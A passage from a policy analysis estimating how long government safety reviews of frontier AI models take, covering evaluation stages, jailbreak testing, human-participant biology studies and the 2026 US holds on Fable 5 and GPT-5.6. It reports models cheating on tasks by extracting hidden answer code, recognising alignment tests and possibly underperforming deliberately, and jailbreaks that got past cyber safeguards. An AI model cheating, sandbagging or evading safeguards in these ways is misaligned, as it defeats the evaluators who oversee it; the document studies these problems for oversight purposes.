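Once officials have provisionally placed a model, they know which tests it needs, and the review period has to leave time for them. Some tests take hours and others take months. Many can run at the same time, so adding up the lengths of all the tests would greatly overstate how long the review takes.

### The parts of a review

| Part | What it has to wait for | Does it take longer for a more capable model? |
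|---|---|---|
| Secure access | An agreement with the developer | Slightly, as security rules tighten |
| Automated tests | Secure access | Yes, because capable models make use of longer runs |
| Elicitation | The first automated results | Yes, because there are more tools and methods to try |
| Long autonomous tasks | Working tools from elicitation | Yes, more than other computer-based tests |
| Expert attack on the safeguards | Nearly finished safeguards | Mainly if the safeguards are stronger |
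| Studies with human participants | A settled version of the model and trained participants | Hardly, but officials need them more often |
| Analysis and decision | All the other results | Yes, as the model's behaviour gets harder to interpret |

Before testing starts, testers need secure machines or accounts, an agreement on who may see the results, and usually both the version of the model customers will get and one that refuses less. METR (2026) had both versions for its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide and the company's answers to a questionnaire about risk. A government with a standing agreement can settle nearly all of this before the model arrives. Without one, the two sides may lose time negotiating terms, and the developer may have nobody experienced in the work, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding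 External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

Testing and elicitation then form a loop. Testers run the tasks, read what the model did, find that it failed because a tool crashed or it ran out of attempts, fix the problem and run the tasks again. These rounds have to happen one after another, because testers don't know what to fix until they have read the last results.

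If testers stop too early, they learn little. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic admitted that one sabotage-related test had clearly failed to draw out the model's ability. The company had no replacement ready.

Meanwhile, other teams can attack the safeguards and run studies with participants, so a review takes as long as its slowest sequence of tasks. If the cyber tests take 12 days, the biology tests 9 and the attack on the safeguards 8, three teams working in parallel finish in 12 days, while a single team needs 29.

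### Human hours and running hours

A model can take a very different amount of time on a task than a skilled person would. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

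AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. A model that took 1,000 steps, rereading 98,000 tokens of earlier work and writing 2,000 new ones at each step, would use the whole allowance. At 100 new tokens a second, the writing would take about five and a half hours, plus the time to run the model's commands. Ten attempts on separate machines could finish the same day, although each represents work that would take a person half a week.

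Running time still grows as models improve. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of larger limits more widely, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and token limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens and solved harder tasks with them. A test with a small fixed limit may therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than it did for the last.

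At the pace in the example above, an attempt lasts about eight minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI uses to compare models over time, and five and a half hours with a limit of 100 million. There is no natural stopping point, so testers have to decide how much an attacker could plausibly spend and stop there.

Extra computers shorten testing only up to a point. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing the tokens among many short attempts worked least well on tasks such as software engineering, where the model builds on the effects of its earlier actions. The same is probably true of long cyberattacks. In tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model search widely used software for flaws in supervised campaigns lasting several days.

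Extra computers do help with repeated attempts, because the attempts can run at the same time. Three successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Twelve successes in 40 would narrow that range to between 17% and 47%. Running 40 attempts would cost four times as much but take no extra days if the developer supplies enough computing power.

### Building and timing long tasks

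People usually take longer to build a long task than a model takes to attempt it. They have to set up the computers, write the scoring rule, remove shortcuts and pay experts to do the task so they can time it. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

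METR has the same difficulty with software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Adding twenty 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of expert work, or six weeks for ten experts working full-time, which alone is longer than the US review period.

New tasks don't stay hard for long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models improved faster than that. Even at the estimated rate, a test suite whose longest tasks are four times as long as the best model can complete would stay hard for only about nine months. Developers face the same problem, and two of the five cyber capability tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 were new.

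Testers therefore need to keep building tasks between reviews, so that a more capable model adds little to a review beyond running time. If they start building only when the model arrives, the review could last months.

They can also save work by testing for a threshold instead of measuring a time horizon. An official who wants to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network doesn't need to know whether its time horizon is 20 hours or 200. But the test network has to be well defended. AISI's two attack ranges had no active defenders when it tested Mythos Preview, so AISI could conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but couldn't tell whether it could attack hardened ones. AISI is now building defended ranges.

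### Interpreting the results

A score can depend heavily on what testers count as success. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its usual test software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate as 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, about 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

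Someone has to find the cheating, decide how to treat it, and perhaps repair the tasks and run them again, so a faster computer would not have resolved this.

Analysing test results is likely to take longer with later models, even when the test stays the same, because later models appear to recognise tests more often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. When a model performs badly after remarking that it is in a test, testers need to work out whether it failed or deliberately underperformed.

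### Attacking the safeguards

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, a single method that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final set worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

OpenAI reports that its outside testers' verified high-severity jailbreaks all failed against the final version, but this is evidence only about attacks the company already knew of. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that, beyond those attacks, the public has only OpenAI's word. The attack took less than a working day, but a review also needs time for the developer to respond and for testers to try again.

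Showing that safeguards are strong takes longer than showing that they are weak. Suppose officials want safeguards that withstand, on average, more than 6 hours of expert attack, and breakthroughs come at random. If the true average were only 6 hours, a team would have about a 5% chance of attacking for 18 hours without success. Eighteen hours without a breakthrough is therefore fairly good evidence that the safeguards meet the standard. If officials raise the standard to 60 hours, they need 180 hours without a breakthrough for the same confidence. Three attackers working six hours a day would need one day for the lower standard and ten for the higher.

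Repeat tests can be much faster. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI automatically reran the jailbreaks from earlier test periods and had automated attackers look for new ones. Rerunning old jailbreaks is a quick way to check whether a fix has reopened an old vulnerability, though human experts may still think of attacks that the automated attackers miss.

### Studies with human participants

Some questions require tests with human participants, because a model may answer laboratory questions better than an expert and still be of little use to a novice who can't keep cells alive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked through laboratory tasks that together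 stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The laboratory work ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

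The result was weak evidence of safety because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, they would have needed roughly 600 people for an 80% chance.

Adding participants need not make the trial longer, but it would require more laboratory space, and the trial already ran morning and afternoon shifts. Cell growth also limits how fast the work can go, since participants had to carry living cells through three rounds of it. The cells take the same time to grow however capable the model is, so the length of such a study depends little on capability. A model that helped novices a great deal might even need a smaller trial, because a large effect is easier to detect.

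OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the trial, and the researchers added it for the last two weeks. They published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models. Officials could act before a paper was ready, but they would still need the eight weeks of laboratory work, plus time beforehand for recruitment, training and ethical approval. Written planning exercises are faster, but they can't test manual skill.

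### How long outside evaluators have had

Testers have mostly had far less time than this. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to examine GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* describes this as a fall of over 95% from the six months or more for GPT-4.

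The comparison exaggerates the change. The GPT-4 figure covers a whole campaign with many experts, while the o3 figure is the shortest access anyone reported. METR, for instance, worked on o3 for three weeks.

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that evaluators and developers have stated:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Stated time before release |
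|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (15 days according to OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, with access from 4 weeks before |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
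| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model did the research for this list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. Other sources confirm three entries: METR says it received GPT-5 four weeks before release, Charnock and colleagues report the short access to Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's system card lists 2 to 9 April as the dates for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The list also leaves out every evaluation whose length nobody disclosed.

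Access periods did not lengthen as models improved. The longest documented period was METR's in August 2025, and the shortest was AISI's six months later, with a more capable model. In September 2026, Anthropic gave AISI no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). These periods mostly reflect what developers offered, so they are poor evidence of how much time the tests need.

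The work that testers left undone is better evidence of how long testing takes. Apollo Research expected the experiments it needed for Opus 4.6 to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Charnock and colleagues conclude that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, which just fits within the US order's 30 days if testers start on the first day.

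Developers can test for longer because they have the model throughout training. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical cyber level after weeks of testing.

### Estimates for the three example models

The parts combine into a simple formula:

review period = set-up + the longer of (rounds × days per round) and (human study) + decision

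A round includes running the tests and analysing the results. The figures below are illustrative and are given in calendar days for model A (the small update), model B (the clear advance) and model C (the possible severe harm).

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Rounds × days per round | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 6 × 5 = 30 | 8 × 6 = 48 |
| Human study alongside | None | None | 60 |
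| Decision | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Review period | 12 | 40 | 70 |

For A, testers rerun existing tests, compare the results with the previous model's and look into anything odd. B needs longer runs, better tools and at least one retest of its safeguards. C also needs a study of whether people with little training can use it to do serious harm. The study takes 60 days, and the 48 days of computer-based testing happen during that time, so they don't add to the total.

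A would fit well within the US limit of 30 days. B would exceed it by 10 days and C by 40, though all three would have fitted within the 90 days of the May draft. Only A would fit within the 14 days that some companies wanted.

B's estimate depends on the length and number of rounds. If each round took three days instead of five, the review would last 5 + 18 + 5 = 28 days and fit within the 30-day limit. With five-day rounds, one extra round would bring it to 45 days. Officials should record how long their rounds take, since a difference of two days per round determines whether the review meets the limit.

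C's estimate is probably too low. Sixty days is roughly the length of the biology trial's laboratory phase, so it would be enough only if the participants, laboratory and approvals were ready when the model arrived and the results could be analysed in five days. Officials could shorten the review by running the study earlier, on a checkpoint. C would then need 5 + 48 + 5 = 58 days.

That risks producing a result that doesn't apply to the version customers get, because the model may change a lot after the human study. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the later one completed an attack range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one. That difference could be luck, but the later checkpoint also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it.

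### What more staff can shorten

The US testing center has about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. In the summer, House members were working on a bill that would raise the US center's funding to $20 million, and a broader draft bill would authorise $100 million.

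Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American center found. That suggests the British testers achieve more, but the comparison is imperfect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried in Hindustan Times, reports that officials told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments but keep testing. The center's budget also excludes staff from the NSA and other agencies that take part in the new review.

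With five developers under agreement, the center may also receive several models together, and some may have to wait for testers.

More staff can test for several kinds of harm at once, read results faster and attack the safeguards in shifts. They can't speed up a single long run, a developer's repairs or the growth of cells. Suppose each of B's five-day rounds consists of two days of running and three of analysis. If doubling the number of analysts halved the analysis time, a round would take 3.5 days and the review would take 5 + 21 + 5 = 31 days. With three times as many analysts, it would take 28 days. Adding more analysts could never bring it below 22 days, because the six runs take 12 days and set-up and decision take another 10.

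Hiring analysts would not change the 70 days for C. The money would be better spent paying in advance for a laboratory and a pool of trained participants, or building long tasks between reviews.

### Evaluation by AI models

AI models can already do much of the reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using one to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs that GPT-5 was holding back, which also caught many cases of cheating. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an older Claude model to run and score about 2,400 simulated investigations of the model's behaviour. It also had a Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance, and a researcher checked the ones it flagged.

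Screening transcripts with an AI model can save a lot of labour. If a person needs half an hour per transcript, reading 1,000 transcripts takes 500 hours, or two and a half weeks for five people. If the model flags 50 of them, and people read those and a random 100 of the rest, the reading takes 75 hours, or about two days for the same five people.

The random sample is necessary because an AI reviewer can miss things. Anthropic found no explicit underperformance but warned that sufficiently subtle cases could easily escape such a check. It also looked for tasks on which later versions of Opus 4.6 scored clearly worse than earlier ones. It found eight among roughly 200 and had no clear explanation for two of them. AI review had narrowed the work to a few hard cases that people still had to examine. As models improve, testers will also have to rely more often on a reviewer less capable than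 the model under test.

AI-run evaluation can probably offset much of the growth in analysis time, but not the growth in running time. If it cut B's analysis from three days per round to one, the review would take 28 days. If B's successor then needed runs of four days instead of two, each round would take five days again and the review would again take 40.

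## What the first government reviews and holds took

By the estimates above, testing would take about 12 days for a small update and 70 or more for a model that may do severe harm. The two US holds of known length in 2026 were near the bottom of that range. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for 13 days at the government's request, and a Commerce Department order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from its users for 19 days. The government also examined at least one later model, GPT-6 Astra, and received early access to another, Gemini 4 Argon, but no one has said how long either process took.

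### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the June order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

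Export controls can apply inside the country because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology may count as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies could breach the rules even through automated systems that pass prompts to a controlled model. The June order's clause against mandatory licensing didn't protect Anthropic, because Commerce used a different power.

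The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive contained no details of the security concern, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence by that evening.

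Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government has not published its own analysis. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get from other models.

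Officials also had evidence from before the release. The US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

Commerce issued the directive, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

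Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so some disruption to users continued after the shutdown ended. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that materially advance national-security capabilities, along with staff and computing power for testing.

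On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added the safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Accounts of the shutdown's length vary. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it down to two weeks, while DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* gives three. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) gives 18 days, and De Mooy gives 19. Both exact figures are defensible. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but customers got the model back on the 19th day, so 19 is the right figure for the effect on users.

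### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

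On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The government cited no legal power to compel this, and the framework under the June order did not exist yet. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

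CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release. OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the restricted rollout began.

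Altman said officials had flagged concerns and that OpenAI "made many changes", but he didn't say what they were, according to The Star's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making 'many changes'* (2026). Based on its own tests, OpenAI had placed Sol below its Critical level for cyber. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

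About 44 days passed between the first government preview and public release. The June order's 30-day limit would not have applied to the last 13 days, because selected companies already had the model by then.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first prominent model the government is known to have reviewed after finishing the August framework. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Neither he nor the administration gave the dates or the findings. If officials began only after they briefed companies on 4 August, they had at most 30 days before the release on 3 September. They could have started earlier under CAISI's existing agreement with OpenAI.

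The known delay to Astra was OpenAI's own choice. The company announced on 7 August that it was slowing development because of the model's cyber abilities. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents some of the company's evidence for Astra's Critical rating. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped its protections and ran commands on the computer.

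OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has not said whether officials asked for any of these changes.

OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). It released the rest of the model to a limited set of organisations first, on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

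Limiting features gives defenders time without keeping the whole model from everyone else. But OpenAI set no date for releasing the restricted features. It said only that it would expand access through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the safeguards.

### Gemini 4 Argon and other autumn models

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google was also voluntarily giving the US government early access. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that wider release would follow testing with US agencies and trusted partners, but Google gave no date. Because the agencies and partners tested the model during the same period, outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was due to the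 government.

No government hold on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, two other autumn models, has become public, though officials may have reviewed them. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos the day OpenAI released Astra. That ban did not end access to Mythos for Anthropic's other customers.

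| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Withdrawal after release | Restricted rollout before public release | Review before release | Early access during a restricted release |
| Main dates in 2026 | Release 9 June; order 12 June; controls lifted 30 June; Fable 5 back 1 July | First preview about late May; selected companies 26 June; public 9 July | Review dates unknown; first customers 3 September | Restricted release 30 September |
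| Legal basis | Export-control directive | None cited; voluntary | Voluntary framework | Voluntary access |
| Who decided | Commerce, under pressure from senior officials | Two White House offices asked; OpenAI agreed | OpenAI decided on release | Google decided on release |
| Known evidence | Amazon's report; tests before release | CAISI's and OpenAI's tests | OpenAI's tests; government results unpublished | Google's tests; government results unpublished |
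| Developer's changes | New classifier | "Many changes", unspecified | More refusals, monitoring and limited cyber features; link to the review unknown | None publicly linked to the review |
| Users' wait because of the government | 19 days for Fable 5; at least 14 for Mythos 5 | 13 days | Unknown; no hold announced | Unknown |

### Did more capable models wait longer?

Nothing in the public cases suggests that the government made more capable models wait longer. Astra was substantially more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the government is not known to have delayed it. This comparison is weak, though, because by September officials had a framework and OpenAI had already held Astra back while it spent weeks strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's own delay gave the government less reason to impose one.

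Comparing versions of the same model removes some of these differences. Mythos 5 had the same abilities as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, so it was more dangerous if misused. But the government let some organisations return to Mythos 5 after 14 days, five days before the public got Fable 5 back. The length of the hold depended more here on who the users were than on the model's capability.

OpenAI's three versions of GPT-5.6 also differed in capability but had the same 13-day wait. OpenAI describes one of them, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public. If the length of review had depended on general capability, Terra would have had a shorter wait than Sol, or none. Officials may have had a reason to treat the versions alike, since OpenAI reported strong improvements in cyber ability for all three when they had more time to reason.

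Capability does seem to have influenced whether the government intervened. Axios' source said it intervened with GPT-5.6 because the model was similar to Mythos. Meta and SpaceXAI, which were trying to catch up with the leaders, released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, and neither reported a government hold. This looks more like a single threshold than a review period that grows with capability.

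### Did the tests decide how long it took?

In the Fable 5 case, the government had to resolve a specific technical question, which was whether Anthropic could block the bypass that Amazon had found. Anthropic built a classifier, CAISI tested it, and Commerce lifted the controls. This supports the view that the shutdown ended because officials had resolved that question.

But CAISI may have finished testing the classifier well before the controls ended. If it finished on 20 June, bargaining or paperwork would account for the last ten days. If it finished on 29 June, the engineering work would account for nearly all of the delay. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published the date, so the 18 days are poor evidence of how long such a repair takes.

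The two sides also had no shared standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic and partners including Amazon have started work on one. Their draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. With a shared standard, officials might still have scored it differently, but both sides would have known where they disagreed.

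Politics probably affected the Fable 5 decision more than the later ones. Anthropic had a tense relationship with the administration, and Transformer describes senior officials arguing over access while technical staff tested the model. But the administration restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks of restricting Anthropic's, so hostility towards Anthropic can't explain the whole policy.

Before the final tests of GPT-5.6, Altman told staff in a memo reported on 25 June that he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later", and OpenAI released it 14 days after that. OpenAI and the government may have estimated how long the remaining tests would take, or they may have agreed on a politically acceptable delay and fitted the tests into it. Altman's account of "many changes" suggests that the tests affected the product, but they probably affected the release date less, since it hardly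 moved.

Neither hold ended because a public deadline passed. The administration published no end date for the Fable 5 controls, and the GPT-5.6 restriction ended after officials signalled that they were satisfied. De Mooy points out that nobody had defined when the GPT-5.6 review period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it expired. If officials had found a serious problem on 8 July, neither they nor OpenAI would have had a rule for what to do next.

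GPT-5.6 was released publicly 44 days after its first preview, close to the 40 days estimated earlier for model B, the hypothetical clear advance. This doesn't confirm the estimate, because much of the first month may have gone to briefings and meetings, and the number of days spent on testing is not public.

### Withdrawal compared with delay

Withdrawing a model after release usually harms users more than delaying it for the same time, because some have already built it into their work. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that the software company Vercel cut off Fable 5 for everyone using its AI service and did not know if or when access would return. De Mooy writes that universities, health systems and banks face the same risk when they depend on a frontier model.

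Suppose a new model saves a business one hour of work a day compared with the old one, and switching its systems between models takes 12 hours of work each way. If the model's release is delayed by 13 days, the business loses 13 hours. If the model is released and then withdrawn for 13 days, the business loses 37 hours, because it also spends 24 hours switching to the old model and back. With a 19-day withdrawal, it would lose 43 hours.

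The two are not always clearly distinct, because some outsiders use a model before its public release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Theo Browne, who runs a chatbot platform, on how badly he missed GPT-5.6 after losing his early access. Axios does not link that loss to the government's request.

Many more people can also probe a model after release, and they may find weaknesses that official testers missed. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch, but Amazon's report still led to the shutdown. A slightly longer review probably would not have avoided the problem. Review can reduce the number of weaknesses, but Anthropic says that probably no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks.

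If the danger is real, delay has a clear advantage because nobody outside the early testers can misuse the model in the meantime. Fable 5 was public for three days before the directive, and withdrawing it could not undo anything people had already done with it.

### Effects on users and revenue

No published study has measured how much work or revenue was lost because of the June shutdown, and Anthropic's two statements give no figure for either. The company described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that appears to count everyone who could use it rather than those who did in its first three days.

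Anthropic's lost revenue was smaller than Fable 5's expected sales, because customers could still pay for the company's other models. Suppose customers would have spent $10 million a day on Fable 5 and moved 70% of that to older models. A 19-day shutdown would then cost Anthropic $57 million in sales, not $190 million. Anthropic has not published Fable 5's expected daily sales or the share of spending that moved to its other models.

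Customers also had fewer alternatives than usual, because GPT-5.6 did not reach the public until eight days after Fable 5 returned. Some who might have switched to a newer rival model probably used an older Claude model or GPT-5.5 instead. A similar shutdown could hurt a developer much more if its competitors had just released stronger models.

### What unpublished results leave unknown

Because nobody has to disclose a review or its results, outsiders can't know how many models the government has reviewed, when most reviews started, what officials found or whether the developers fixed it. They also can't tell whether a shorter review would have found the same problems.

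Altman called the Astra review "productive," which could mean that officials found a serious flaw that OpenAI repaired, or that they found nothing and helped the company reassure its customers. He also has reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which may have influenced his description.

The public cases are probably not typical, because a shutdown attracts far more attention than a quick review without problems. Suppose the government had reviewed ten models, eight for five days each and the other two for 13 and 19 days. The average would be 7.2 days. Someone who knew only about the two long cases would calculate an average of 16 days and might make that the standard review period, even though most models had needed only five.

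## Review periods in other countries and other industries

The two US holds in the summer of 2026 lasted 13 and 19 days, but officials improvised both, so they are poor evidence of how long an established procedure would take. China has required companies to file public generative AI services since 2023, and governments have reviewed drugs, mergers, exports and aircraft for decades. The periods for these reviews range from 30 days to several years. Much of the difference comes from what officials have to do in that time, and the rule for what happens if they don't finish also matters.

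| Review | Usual or stated length | If officials have not finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Public generative AI services, China | About two months on average in Beijing | The service stays off the market |
| Most advanced AI models, EU | No waiting period before release | The developer may release |
| New drugs, US | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, after a 60-day filing check | The drug stays off the market |
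| Mergers, US | 30 days, and much longer for a few | The companies may merge |
| Foreign investment, US | 45 days, then up to 45 more for an investigation | Officials must clear the deal or refer it to the president |
| Encryption exports, US | 30 days | The company may export |
| Aircraft and reactor designs, US | Several years | The design stays unapproved |

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, according to China Daily. They require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. A company that uses a model only for its own work doesn't have to file.

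The company first tests its own service. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it must not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The company then files through its local cyberspace authority, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes the completed filings. A business that builds an application on another company's filed model needs only a local registration, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) explains. Both kinds of service must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

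In February 2026, Beijing officials said the average filing there now took two months and credited one-on-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials were describing their own performance, and some filings may have taken much longer than the average. The two months may also not include the company's own testing.

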